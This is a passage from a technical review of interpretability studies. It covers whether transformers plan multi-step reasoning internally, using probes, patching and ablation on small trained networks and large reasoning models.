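| Necessary | Whether the answer depends on a quantity | Glands: yes. Walruses: no. |
| Dependency | Whether one quantity depends on another, directly or through others | Glands depend on ilea. |
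| Known | Whether the solution has already computed it | Ilea: yes. Manatees: no. |
| Value | Its value, if known | Ilea: 18. |
| Ready | Whether the next step could compute it | Manatees and walruses: yes. Glands: no. |
| Ready and necessary | Whether the next step could compute it and the answer depends on it | Manatees: yes. Walruses: no. |

An ordinary probe predicts one fixed property, but each of these properties concerns a quantity the researchers choose. Ye and colleagues therefore cut the text off at the point of interest, added the name of a quantity, and ran the trained network on the result with its weights frozen. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the last token's final hidden state. They also trained a small adjustment to the input vectors to help the network handle the unfamiliar format.

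This extra training might have taught the probe to solve the task by itself. As a control, the researchers trained the same classifier and adjustment on a transformer with random weights. The probe did clearly better on the trained network, except on the hardest problems, so the information it finds comes mainly from what the network learned in training.

The table shows how accurately the probes identified necessary quantities before the solution began. In the "moved" columns, the researchers kept the problem but asked about a different, randomly chosen quantity. The first two rows are for networks trained on up to 15 operations, and the last two for networks trained on up to 21.

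| Operations in the original problem | Question last | Question last, moved | Question first | Question first, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.8% | 93.4% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| 23 | 94.7% | 95.9% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| 21 | 99.6% | 89.6% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| 32 | 95.5% | 92.0% | 99.3% | 97.2% |

The network can determine whether a quantity is necessary without any written steps. Ye and colleagues conclude that it plans ahead by identifying all the necessary quantities before it writes anything, but the timing is a little less certain. The probe adds a quantity's name to the text, and the network then runs all of its layers on the name, so it may work out whether the quantity is necessary only at that point.

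The dependency results are more surprising. Before the question appeared, the probes could recover which quantities depended on which others, even for quantities that turned out to be irrelevant. Always guessing "no" would be right 83% of the time, so Ye and colleagues also scored the "yes" and "no" cases separately. When the question came last, accuracy was above 98% for both. The training solutions never require this information about irrelevant quantities, but it may still be useful because the network can't determine which dependencies will matter until the question appears.

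### Mistakes that show up early

If the network relies on the information the probes find, errors in that information should turn up in its solutions. Ye and colleagues tested this on problems in which the question had been moved, where correct solutions sometimes contained unnecessary steps. Solutions to the 15-operation problems with the question last contained 332 such steps. For 227 of them, or 68%, the probe had wrongly labelled the step's quantity as necessary before the solution began. Across all quantities, the probe was wrong only about 7% of the time.

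Ye and colleagues also looked at the first faulty step in each wrong solution, which usually computed a quantity too early. The probe for "ready and necessary" was at least 98% accurate overall, but it gave false positives on about 40 to 60% of these faulty steps. Many mistakes therefore reflect errors in the hidden states, not just randomness in sampling tokens. This is stronger evidence than probe accuracy alone, but it is still correlational because they did not change the hidden states to see whether the solutions would change too.

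Depth mattered more than parameter count. A 20-layer network solved 87% of the 32-operation problems, while a 4-layer network with about twice as many parameters solved 27%. In the deeper network, early layers were best at identifying necessary quantities close to the question in the dependency graph, and later layers were better at those further away. We would expect this pattern if the network worked backwards from the question, layer by layer.

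### Moving the question

The networks may produce short solutions for a simpler reason. In the training problems, the question is always about the quantity at the end of the dependency graph, which no other quantity depends on. A network could leave out unneeded quantities, such as the walruses, by always working towards that final quantity, regardless of the question. Puduppully and colleagues trained networks of the same kind to test this.

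They first trained a network on solutions that computed every quantity in the problem. On 15-operation problems, only 40% of its solutions contained no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% after standard training. The network therefore learns to write short solutions from the training examples.

They then tested the network that had standard training on problems whose question had been moved from the original endpoint to another quantity. On problems needing 20 operations, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. On larger problems with more irrelevant sentences, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Of the unnecessary quantities the network computed, 89–97% were on the path to the original endpoint, although only 18–28% of all irrelevant quantities in the problems were on that path.

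Puduppully and colleagues conclude that short solutions are not enough to show planning. These leftover steps suggest that the network partly follows a familiar route. But over 90% of correct solutions still had no unnecessary steps after the question moved, and a network that ignored the question would probably have done much worse. The probe results in the table above are also mixed. Accuracy usually fell when the question moved but stayed around 90% or higher.

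The new study also checked whether correct answers came with valid solutions. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers had an invalid solution, but with 23 operations 31.6% did. Just over half of those invalid solutions had correct format and arithmetic but didn't match the problem, typically because a step used the wrong quantities. This network solved 58% of the 23-operation problems, against 78% for Ye and colleagues' 12-layer network, so a better network might produce fewer invalid solutions, but doubling the amount of training didn't help.

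Another experiment tested whether written steps must be readable to be useful. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled roughly the first fifth of the tokens in each training solution, so the network learned to write a jumble followed by normal steps. It solved 84% of the 20-operation problems, about the same as a network trained on intact solutions, while a network trained to answer without steps solved 18%. The jumble still contained the names and numbers from the first steps, which may have been enough for the network to work out the later ones.

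### Searching a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) worked out in much more detail how a small network solves a problem in stages. Their prompt lists a tree's 15 edges in random order, then gives a goal (a node at the end of a branch) and the root. The network must write the path from the root to the goal.

Even the first step is difficult, because if the root has two branches, the network has only a single forward pass to find out which one contains the goal. Searching up from the goal is easier than searching down from the root, since every node has only one parent, while searching down could mean exploring many branches.

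Brinkmann and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters on 150,000 trees. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. Suppose the correct path is R → A → C → G, where R is the root and G is the goal. To choose the first step, the network does the following:

1. In layer 1, attention combines the two ends of each edge. The hidden state at the end of the edge C → G, for example, now contains both C and G. The same layer copies the goal, G, into the hidden state of the prompt's last token.
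2. In layer 2, attention at the last token finds the edge that leads to G and copies in its starting point, C.
3. In layer 3, it finds the edge that leads to C and copies in A.
4. In layer 4, it finds the edge that leads to A and copies in R. The network is already at R, so the next node to write is A.

This is backward chaining. The first layer only prepares the edges, and each later layer climbs one level of the tree, so a six-layer network can climb at most five levels. The network writes the path from the root to the goal but searches from the goal to the root, so the order of the written steps is a poor guide to the order of the computation, even though both follow the same tree.

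If layer 3 finds the node two levels above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position. Brinkmann and colleagues swapped the outputs of each layer's attention in this way. The network performed almost as well as before on paths of up to five edges, which supports this account.

The network handles longer paths by splitting them up. While searching upwards from the goal, it also searches upwards from other nodes and stores the partial paths at tokens whose own content it no longer needs, such as commas. If the last token holds B → C → G and a comma holds A → E → B, the final layers can join them at B. A probe recovered these partial paths with an F1 score of 0.93. Replacing the hidden states at the storage tokens with ones from another tree made no difference on paths of up to four edges and very little difference on five-edge paths,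 but had a significant effect on longer ones.

These partial paths fit the definition of decomposition, since the network solves smaller path problems and combines the results. It solves them in parallel, before it can determine which ones it will need. When this isn't enough, it uses a heuristic that favours branches that don't end at the next node.

The researchers examined the mechanism only for prompts that list the edges from the bottom of the tree up, though they saw signs of similar mechanisms with other orders. They also gave each node two different tokens, one for the start of an edge and one for the end, which ordinary text doesn't do. They say it is unclear whether large language models use similar mechanisms.

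### When the order of the premises changes

A small change in the training data can prevent this kind of structure from forming. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained 12-layer networks to answer chains of additions and subtractions without writing any steps. A typical problem is "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, what is c?"

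When the equations always appeared in the order needed to solve them, the network solved every problem with up to five steps, the maximum in its training data. It also solved 99% of problems with six steps and nearly 90% with seven. Patching showed that it computed the intermediate results in sequence. Lin and colleagues changed the numbers in the first two equations, sometimes changing the value of b and sometimes keeping it the same. When b stayed the same, the effect of patching faded after the second equation. This suggests that the later calculation used the value of b and not the numbers that produced it.

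They then trained another network on the same kind of problem with the equations in random order. Its accuracy fell to about 40% on five-step problems. The errors had a clear pattern, which the table shows for five-step problems with the equations in their natural order:

| Equations that subtract a variable | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 3% |

In the example above, no equation subtracts a variable, so a solver can ignore the letters and add the signed numbers in any order: 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. If the second equation were b = 3 − a, the numbers that make up a would change sign, and this shortcut would give the wrong answer.

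The shortcut also does fairly well on the training problems. Each equation after the first has a 25% chance of subtracting a variable, so 32% (0.75⁴) of five-step problems contain no such equation. That is not far below the network's overall accuracy. Training seems to have led the network to this shortcut, and it didn't go on to learn the harder method that always works.

Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in four large models from 2024 when the models had to answer immediately. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two of the equations subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems with no such equations. The order of the equations made much less difference, as in the small network with the shortcut. The researchers could not look inside GPT-4o, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the model wasn't reliably working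 through the steps internally.

### The first turn on a star

A path-star graph is a set of separate paths of equal length that start from one central node. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, designed a task on these graphs to expose a weakness in how language models learn. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names the central node and the end of one path. The network must write that path from the centre.

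Only the first turn is difficult. After that, each node has a single outward edge, so the next node is easy to look up. In normal training, the network receives the correct earlier nodes whenever it predicts the next one, and it quickly learns this lookup. It can then predict every node except the first without searching for the goal. The later nodes then provide no training signal for the search, which is too hard to learn from the first node alone.

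*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that a network first learned the centre and the goal, whose positions never change, and then the nodes along the path. Its accuracy on the first turn improved on the training examples, which it was memorising, but stayed at chance on new ones. When Bachmann and Nagarajan stopped showing networks the correct earlier nodes during training, which made the lookup impossible, the networks could learn the first turn. The architecture therefore doesn't prevent them from learning it.

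Brinkmann and colleagues' network succeeded, although it also learned by predicting the next node on paths written from the root. The shape of the graphs probably explains the difference. Their trees can branch at any level, so later choices also depend on the goal, and some goals are only a step or two away. The network can learn these easy cases first. On a star, only the first turn requires a search, and that search always covers the whole path.

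In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) turned the task into arithmetic. They fine-tuned two small pretrained models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, rather than training from scratch. In one problem, two chains of variables start from n = 10. One chain is l = n + 19, j = l + 17, x = j + 2. The model has to find x, so the other chain is irrelevant.

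A forward solution starts with n, and the solver must immediately choose the right chain. A reverse solution starts with x and substitutes one variable at a time: x = j + 2 = l + 19 = n + 38 = 48. This requires no choices because each variable has only one definition. The reverse solution is in effect a written version of the kind of backward search that Brinkmann and colleagues found inside their network.

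Models trained on reverse solutions quickly became almost perfect. Models trained on forward solutions got steadily better at solving a problem on the first attempt, but with further training they became less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. They became very confident about the first turn whether or not it was correct, so they tended to make the same mistake across attempts. Rewording the problem without changing its meaning could change which chain they chose, suggesting that they relied on irrelevant cues. Adding a short reason for each choice to the forward solutions prevented the decline.

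Nguyen and colleagues describe these choices as points where the preceding text doesn't give a model enough information to learn which way to go. The prompt determines the right chain, and a search would find it, but the training solutions leave the search out, as polished solutions often do. The same difficulty arises in spontaneous decomposition, because a worked solution usually shows the sub-problems its author chose but not how the author found them.

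The task becomes much easier when the graph is in the network's weights instead of the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to memorise the individual edges of one very large star, along with the full paths to some of its endpoints. The networks could then write the paths to the other endpoints, including the first turn. The researchers found that the learned vectors for the nodes reflected distances across the whole graph, even between nodes that had never appeared together in training.

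This arrangement lets the network compare distances instead of following the path edge by edge, so a geometry that mirrors the graph seems to replace step-by-step computation here. A similar geometry in a larger model would not be a sign that the model splits its problems into steps.

### Taking the written steps away

A network that can't learn a calculation from final answers alone may still learn it from written steps, and then do it without writing them. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, using the multiplication of two four-digit numbers. They first trained a network to write out the partial products and running totals before the answer. In each round of training, they removed eight more tokens from the start of this working, until only the question and the answer remained.

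The final network had just two layers, yet it got every test problem right. An identical network that trained only on questions and answers got about 1% right, as did one with 12 layers. (Bai and colleagues mention an earlier 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% with ordinary fine-tuning, so final answers alone can be enough for a large model.)

The middle digits of the answer are the hardest because they depend on the most partial products. For the digit in position k, counting from 0 on the right, the network needs

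ĉₖ = (the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

where aᵢ and bⱼ are digits of the two numbers and rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous position. The digit to write is the last digit of ĉₖ, and the rest is the next carry. For 12 × 34, the sums are 2 × 4 = 8, then 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, then 1 × 3 plus the carry of 1, which is 4. The answer is 408.

In the successful network, each attention head in the first layer attends to one digit from each number at a time. This produces a partial product, which the network stores in the hidden state at that position. When the network later writes a digit of the answer, its second layer attends to the positions that hold the relevant products. These steps form a small tree, with digits feeding into products and products into the answer. A probe recovered ĉₖ much more accurately from this network than from the one trained only on answers.

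The tree comes from attention patterns, which show where the network gets its information but not what would happen without it. A separate experiment gives better evidence that the running total was what had been missing. Bai and colleagues trained a new two-layer network without written steps but with a second training objective, predicting ĉₖ at each digit, and it reached 99% accuracy. They had to know the right sub-result in advance, which is the same kind of help that Wies and colleagues' theory assumes.

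The way a problem is written may affect how much of this structure a network needs. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the digits seem far apart only because the network receives them as a single line of text. When the partial products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step uses only nearby values, and a network with 321 parameters is enough to multiply the numbers.

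### Subgoals without words

Some of the clearest evidence of internal subgoals comes from networks that predict movements instead of words. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) recorded agents visiting coloured locations in a set order while avoiding walls. In one version the agent moved around a grid, and in another it was a simulated four-legged robot that had to control each joint. They trained networks from scratch to predict the agents' next actions and observations, without giving the networks the agents' destinations.

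Linear probes on the grid network could identify the agent's current destination, and they became more confident as the agent moved towards it. To test whether they could control the networks through these destinations, the researchers trained a small matrix U for each one. It changes a hidden state e to

e + Ue

while the network's own weights stay fixed. Applying the matrices in sequence made the networks visit the destinations in that order. This worked even for sequences that were longer than those in training and in new orders. It worked best in the middle layers, although the probes were also accurate in later ones. Information that is easy to read in the last layers may come too late to change what the network does.

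Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a second network to steer the first, without giving it any labels for the destinations. The second network could keep applying the same change to the first network's hidden states or switch to a new one. It learned to switch almost exactly when the agent's destination changed. During training it received the whole recording, including future steps, so it had more information than the first network. When the researchers trained both networks together from the start, the second usually switched only once, at the beginning. Prior training on action prediction therefore seems to have produced the states that correspond to destinations.

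These states also made reinforcement learning much easier. The researchers rewarded the network only if it completed an entire new sequence of destinations. A network choosing one action at a time would succeed by chance about once in a million attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning failed. When the choice was instead among the steering changes, each lasting until the next switch, the network learned to complete the sequences reliably.

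This is a two-level hierarchy, with destinations above individual movements. The researchers built the tasks from separate destinations, so the structure was in the data from the start. The experiments show that outside control can use the subgoal states, but this doesn't mean the network plans a sequence of subgoals by itself.

### From small networks to large ones

These experiments show that next-token training can produce internal structure that matches a problem's dependency graph, and there is good causal evidence that some networks use this structure. The result depends heavily on the data. The order of the equations determines whether the same type of network computes in stages or takes a shortcut, and the shape of a graph can determine whether a network learns to search at all.

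A general-purpose model sees problems like these only occasionally, among other text. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, tested whether a model can learn from such limited exposure. They pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on ordinary text in which 0.09% had been replaced with iGSM problems. The model became much better at iGSM than a similar model trained without them, and slightly but significantly better at problems longer than any it had trained on. It also solved at least one 11-step problem without any unnecessary steps. So the behaviour can develop from a tiny share of the training data, at least when that share consists of clean, uniform examples.

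Bordt and Pawelczyk didn't look at the hidden states, so their model may not have developed the same internal structure. None of the small-network studies shows that large general models use such structure. A large model has enough layers for a long internal search but may not use them that way. Earlier probing work cited by Kobayashi and colleagues found information in hidden states about only the next few tokens.

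## Probes: what hidden states reveal during written reasoning

While a large model writes out a solution, its hidden states might hold a whole tree of subgoals, or only what it needs for the next few words. Three studies from 2026 probed these states for different things: the connections between steps, the kind of step the model is writing, and how much of the solution is fixed in advance.

### Finding a tree that is in the prompt

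Dawes and colleagues developed their H-probes on a task where the prompt shows the correct tree as a text drawing. The tree is binary, with three or seven randomly numbered nodes, and the model has to list the nodes on the shortest path from one node to another. Half of the problems add a third node to visit. Suppose 5 is the root, 0 and 3 are directly below it, 6 and 2 are below 0, and 4 and 1 are below 3. The path from 6 to 4 is then 6, 0, 5, 3, 4.

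The researchers recorded the hidden state at each node in the model's final answer. They reduced each hidden state to 10 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. They then fitted two probes on half of the problems:

- The distance probe is a matrix B that makes (‖Bx − By‖ − d)² as small as possible on average. Here x and y are the reduced hidden states at two nodes, and d is the number of branches between them. The output of B has between two and five dimensions.
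- The depth probe is a vector w that makes (w·x − depth)² as small as possible, with a small penalty on large weights.

In the example, a perfect distance probe would place nodes 6 and 3 three units apart. A perfect depth probe would give 0 for node 5, 1 for nodes 0 and 3, and 2 for nodes 6 and 4.

The best results came from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. It gave the whole path correctly in 88.5% of cases, and its distance probe was typically off by about 0.6 of a branch on held-out problems. A chat model of similar size got 17.9% of the paths right, and its distance probe was typically off by 1.1 branches. The depth probe was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.37 between predicted and true depth in the reasoning model (1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is none).

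Dawes and colleagues then tested the same probes on larger trees, with three or four levels below the root. The distance probe still worked well, but the correlation for depth was only about 0.2 to 0.3. They suggest that a model can represent the distance between two nodes locally, whereas depth requires a stable reference to the root.

The probe may simply be detecting the order of the nodes in the written answer. On a shortest path through a tree, the number of branches between two nodes always equals the number of places between them in the answer. In "6, 0, 5, 3, 4", for example, nodes 6 and 3 are three branches and three places apart. A probe that detected only order would therefore get every distance right on the half of the problems with two nodes to connect, and it would transfer to larger trees. It would do badly on depth, which in this example falls from 2 to 0 and then rises again.

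Problems with three nodes to visit can break this match, because the path may return to nodes it has already passed through. The researchers show several such cases in which repeated visits to a node have similar hidden states, as a real map of the tree would require, but they picked these cases for their clarity. Their baseline, which shuffles the tree's nodes, can't distinguish between the two explanations, because shuffling also breaks the link between distance and written order.

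The directions that the probes found matter for the task, whatever they represent. Removing them lowered the model's accuracy about as much as removing the same number of directions along which the hidden states varied most during reasoning, which is a demanding comparison. When the researchers kept 50 components instead of 10, the probes became more accurate, but removing the directions they found affected the model's output less.

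### The same probes on word problems

GSM8K problems don't come with a tree, so Dawes and colleagues constructed one for each solution. They took 400 traces from the reasoning model and 400 from the chat model, and had a language model identify which earlier steps each step directly depended on. They then averaged the hidden states over each step's tokens and fitted the same two probes.

| | Reasoning model | Chat model |
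|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before any ablation | 91.0% | 76.4% |
| Correlation for distance | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Correlation for depth | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy lost by removing random directions | 2.75 points | 6.23 points |
| Accuracy lost by removing the depth direction | 3.02 points | 18.36 points |
| Accuracy lost by removing the distance directions | 5.49 points | 33.77 points |
| Accuracy lost by removing both | 4.40 points | 39.02 points |

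These correlations are weak. In the reasoning model, the probes account for about 8% of the variation in distance and 24% of the variation in depth (the squared correlations).

The ablation figures cover only problems that the model originally solved, about 364 for the reasoning model. Removing the distance directions made it fail about 20 of these, compared with about 11 for the depth direction and 10 for random directions. Removing the depth direction therefore lost only about one more answer than removing random ones, even though depth was easier to read than distance. Removing both sets of directions did less harm than removing the distance directions alone, which suggests that chance considerably affects these counts.

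Removing the distance directions made the chat model lose about 103 of its 305 correct answers, compared with 19 for random directions, a difference that chance can't explain. Dawes and colleagues think the chat model's computation is more fragile and more concentrated, because it was more sensitive to every kind of ablation and its probes for depth and distance worked best at the same layer. They don't conclude that it represents hierarchy better.

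The researchers also tested the reasoning model on HiBench, a benchmark of tasks about explicit hierarchies, using questions about a tree's leaves and about the common ancestor of two nodes. The depth probe reached a correlation of 0.91, but the distance probe reached only 0.37. Ablation, which removed the probe's directions, had little overall effect. The model answered 33 of 82 common-ancestor questions correctly both before and after ablation, losing 16 correct answers and gaining 16 others. When the researchers removed random directions instead, it lost 9 and gained 11. Removing the probe's directions affected which questions the model got right, but the result doesn't show that the model needed them to answer well. The model got almost all the leaf questions wrong even before ablation.

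The probe results also varied by task, with distance but not depth carrying over to larger trees, and depth being easier to read than distance in GSM8K and HiBench. If the probes had found one general map of hierarchy, we would expect the results for the two properties to match more consistently.

### Depth or position?

In a worked solution, later steps usually depend on earlier ones, so depth in the dependency graph tends to increase with position in the trace. The desk problem's flat trace computes 24, then 16, then 40. The first two steps depend on no earlier step and the third depends on both, so their depths are 0, 0 and 1. The correlation between these depths and the step numbers is 0.87. In a solution where every step depends on the one before, the correlation is 1. A probe that read only the step number could therefore reach the 0.49 that Dawes and colleagues found on GSM8K.

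Hidden states contain the step number. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, had versions of Llama 3.1 8B solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps and recorded the hidden state just before each "Step" label. Linear probes identified the first step with over 99% accuracy at every layer and the second from layer 2 onwards, and they became very accurate for steps three to five in deeper layers. The pattern was already present in the base model. The same probes still identified the first five steps with 83 to 93% accuracy at the best layers when the model chose its own format, so the pattern doesn't depend entirely on the labels.

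Position is harder to read in long traces, but probes can still recover some information about it. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, divided traces into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to identify which part a token came from. On Qwen3-4B, the best probe was right 35.9% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 21.2% on traces longer than any in the probe's training data. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that even this accuracy may partly reflect the number of tokens so far and the usual length of a trace, rather than how much of the problem remains.

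Position may therefore explain much, perhaps all, of the GSM8K depth signal. The chat model's depth probe did slightly better, which fits this explanation because its solutions were shorter and closer to a simple chain, so depth should follow position more closely in them. Position could also contribute to the distance signal, since steps that are close together in a trace often depend on each other. Dawes and colleagues compared their probes only with shuffled labels, which can't detect this problem. A better test would compare steps at the same position but different depths, or reorder a solution without changing its dependencies. For example, a solver can compute 16 before 24 in the desk problem, which changes their positions but leaves both at depth 0.

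### Probing before the trace begins

*LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) probed hidden states without a written trace, so position in the trace couldn't affect the results. It used logic problems made of facts and rules. For example, a problem might state that Anne is kind, kind people are calm, and calm people are quiet. To test the intermediate conclusion "Anne is calm", the researchers would give the model the problem followed by only that statement, and record the statement's hidden states. Linear probes then predicted the statement's depth in the proof, its distance from other statements, and which statements it connected to directly.

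In Qwen3-14B, all three probes did best around layer 25. They did much worse when the researchers left out the facts and rules, replaced the hidden states with word counts, or shuffled the labels. Statements near the start of a proof were easiest to place from earlier layers, and those near the end from later layers. Ye and colleagues saw a similar progression across layers in their small networks.

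This is better evidence than the GSM8K correlations that a large model can represent how the parts of a problem depend on each other, but it has two weaknesses. First, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments, the model may work out where the added text belongs only after reading it. Second, the facts at the start of a proof appear word for word in the problem, while the conclusions don't. A probe could therefore separate many shallow statements from deep ones just by detecting repeats, and none of the three comparisons rules that out.

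Zhong and colleagues also used the probes' predictions to reconstruct each proof's graph at different points in the trace. The reconstructions started out similarly accurate in traces that led to correct and incorrect answers, then improved in the correct traces but hardly changed in the incorrect ones. So even where the probes found some structure at the start, much of the structure became readable only during the reasoning, perhaps because the model had by then written part of the proof.

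In a further test, they changed Qwen3-4B's hidden states after 384 tokens to move the probes' predictions toward the correct proof. The model made three attempts at each of 121 problems that it had originally got wrong. The change raised the number of correct attempts from 47 to 63, and repeating it twice later in the trace raised the number to 73. It made almost no difference on problems that the model had originally got right.

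This suggests that the directions influence the model's reasoning. However, the researchers used the correct proof to calculate each change, so they may have given the model information about the solution rather than strengthened a structure it already had. They also compared the results with those from unchanged hidden states, but a random change of the same size would have been a stricter comparison.

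### What kind of step is the model writing?

Jeong and colleagues studied the type of each step and not its connections. They collected correct solutions to mathematics and theorem problems from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B, and had GPT-5 divide them into spans and label each one. The main analysis uses the eight most useful labels, which would apply to the desk problem roughly like this:

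| Stage | Operation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Extraction | "There are 3 classrooms with 8 desks each." |
| | Direct mapping | "Let L be the library desks, so L = 2 × 8." |
| Plan | Decomposition | "Find the classroom desks and the library desks, then add them." |
| Carry out | Recall | "For equal groups, multiply the number of groups by their size." |
| | Deduction | "Bicycles aren't desks, so they don't count." |
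| | Algebraic manipulation | "T = C + L, so C = T − L." |
| | Arithmetic computation | "3 × 8 = 24." |
| Look back | Final answer | "There are 40 desks." |

Decomposition made up only 285 of about 15,000 labelled spans from Qwen3-8B, or just under 2%. Pardinas and colleagues labelled a similar share of steps, 1.4%, as subgoal setting in their model after reinforcement learning, although the two labelling schemes differ.

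The labels are only moderately reliable. Seven people checked a sample of 84 spans, with three labelling each one. All three agreed on 50 spans, and at least two agreed on 81. GPT-5's label matched the majority on 64 spans, or 76%, compared with about 12.5% for random guessing. The sample included at most 12 spans for each operation, too few to establish how accurate the Decomposition label is. The annotators also didn't check the span boundaries GPT-5 had chosen.

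To build the probe, Jeong and colleagues reduced each span's hidden state to 128 numbers and then to the seven dimensions that best separate the eight labels. For each operation c, they calculated a direction

d = (μ − μ′) / ‖μ − μ′‖

where μ is the average position of the training spans with label c, and μ′ is the average position of all the others. A new span's score for the operation is its position along d. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen span with the label scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

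The probes were tested on spans that had not been used to build them, although 14 of Qwen3-8B's 608 questions contributed traces to both sets. Two simpler classifiers were trained for comparison. One received only the span's position in the trace, and the other received only its words, without their order.

| Model | Position alone | Text alone | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
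| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The hidden states predicted the operation better than position or wording did. When the researchers compared only spans from the same fifth of a trace, the average AUROC for Qwen3-8B was still between 0.916 and 0.973. The GSM8K depth probe lacks this kind of control.

Wording does not explain the whole result. In the early layers, common words such as "so" and "the" had similar hidden states across different operations, but in the middle layers those states separated by operation. The signal was also present at the first token of a span, before the model had written the rest.

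For Decomposition alone, the average AUROC across the middle layers was 0.980 for Qwen3-8B, 0.988 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.908 for Gemma4-31B. But wording is a stronger alternative explanation for these scores than for those of the other labels. Jeong and colleagues also report AUPRC, which is high only if most of the top-scoring spans have the label. Guessing would score about 0.12. The hidden-state probes scored 0.895, 0.935 and 0.649, in the same order, but the classifier that used only words did slightly better. Models tend to use stock phrases when they split a problem into parts, which makes the label easy to predict from the text.

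One comparison suggests that the hidden states distinguish decomposition from similar-sounding text, even if the words alone are usually enough to identify it. For each Decomposition span, the researchers found one span with similar words but a different label, and another with different words but the same label. In every case they tested, the Decomposition probe's score for the original span was closer to its score for the span with the same label.

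### From a type of step to a tree

To find out where the signal comes from, Jeong and colleagues stopped the first token of each span from attending to the 30 tokens before it. On average, this weakened the signal for the upcoming operation. A similar probe for sentence types in a *Harry Potter* novel, such as questions and assertions, showed no such drop overall. In this comparison, the decrease was statistically significant for five of the eight operations but not for Decomposition.

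The intervention shows that earlier text helps form the signal for some operations. It doesn't show that the model uses the signal, because the researchers measured the effect on the hidden state, not on what the model wrote next. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether changing these directions would alter the model's behaviour.

Even a perfect Decomposition probe would leave most of a plan unexamined. If it gives a high score to "Find the classroom desks and the library desks, then add them," it should give a similar score to a sentence that splits a journey into a train ride and a walk. The score doesn't identify the parts, how they connect, or whether the model will still represent the second part after finishing the first. To find a tree of subgoals, a probe would have to recover this information too.

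A strong signal doesn't mean that the step is a good one, either. In traces with wrong answers, the researchers' probes identified the operation almost as well in spans with a factual error (0.955) as in spans without one (0.971). The researchers had too few faulty Decomposition spans to include that label, but the result suggests that these probes mostly detect a passage's purpose.

### How far ahead can a probe read?

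If a model had a detailed plan, its hidden states should contain information about text it hasn't written yet. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested this with a probe called Tele-Lens. It takes the hidden state h for one token at one layer and calculates

h′ = GELU((h + e)A)B

p = softmax(h′L)

The matrix A compresses the vector to 256 numbers, and B expands it again. GELU is a nonlinear function, so the probe can find some information that a linear probe would miss. L is the model's own matrix for turning a hidden state into token scores, and the researchers left it unchanged. Softmax turns the scores into the probabilities p. The vector e specifies how far ahead the probe predicts.

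They trained separate probes to predict each of the next eight tokens, the final answer and the total length of the trace. For the final answer they left out e, and for length they replaced L with a layer that outputs a single number. The 12 tasks fall into three groups:

| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Explicit procedures | Parity (does a digit appear an odd or even number of times?), Cycle (does a path connect two points?), Subsum (the last digit of the largest sum of numbers that aren't next to each other in a list) |
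| Mathematics and logic | GSM8K, MATH, AIME 2025, MuSR (deductions from stories), Zebra (logic grids) |
| Knowledge and reading | CommonsenseQA, MMLU, QuALITY, GPQA |

The researchers turned the mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions so that every task had a fixed set of possible answers. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on all 12 tasks with reinforcement learning. The smaller model wrote much shorter and more regular traces, so the researchers expected it to show as much planning as they were likely to find.

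On Parity, both models go through the digits one by one and keep a count. The table shows the average probability that the probe gave to the correct answer at different points in this process, where 0.5 is a guess:

| Point in the trace | Task-trained model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| After the second-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |
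| Highest value after that | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Probes could not recover the answer from the hidden states until the model had counted the last digit, one step before it gave its answer. All the digits were in the prompt, so a model that looked ahead by even one digit could have determined the answer sooner. On the Cycle task, probes could also recover the answer only once the model had traced a complete path or cycle.

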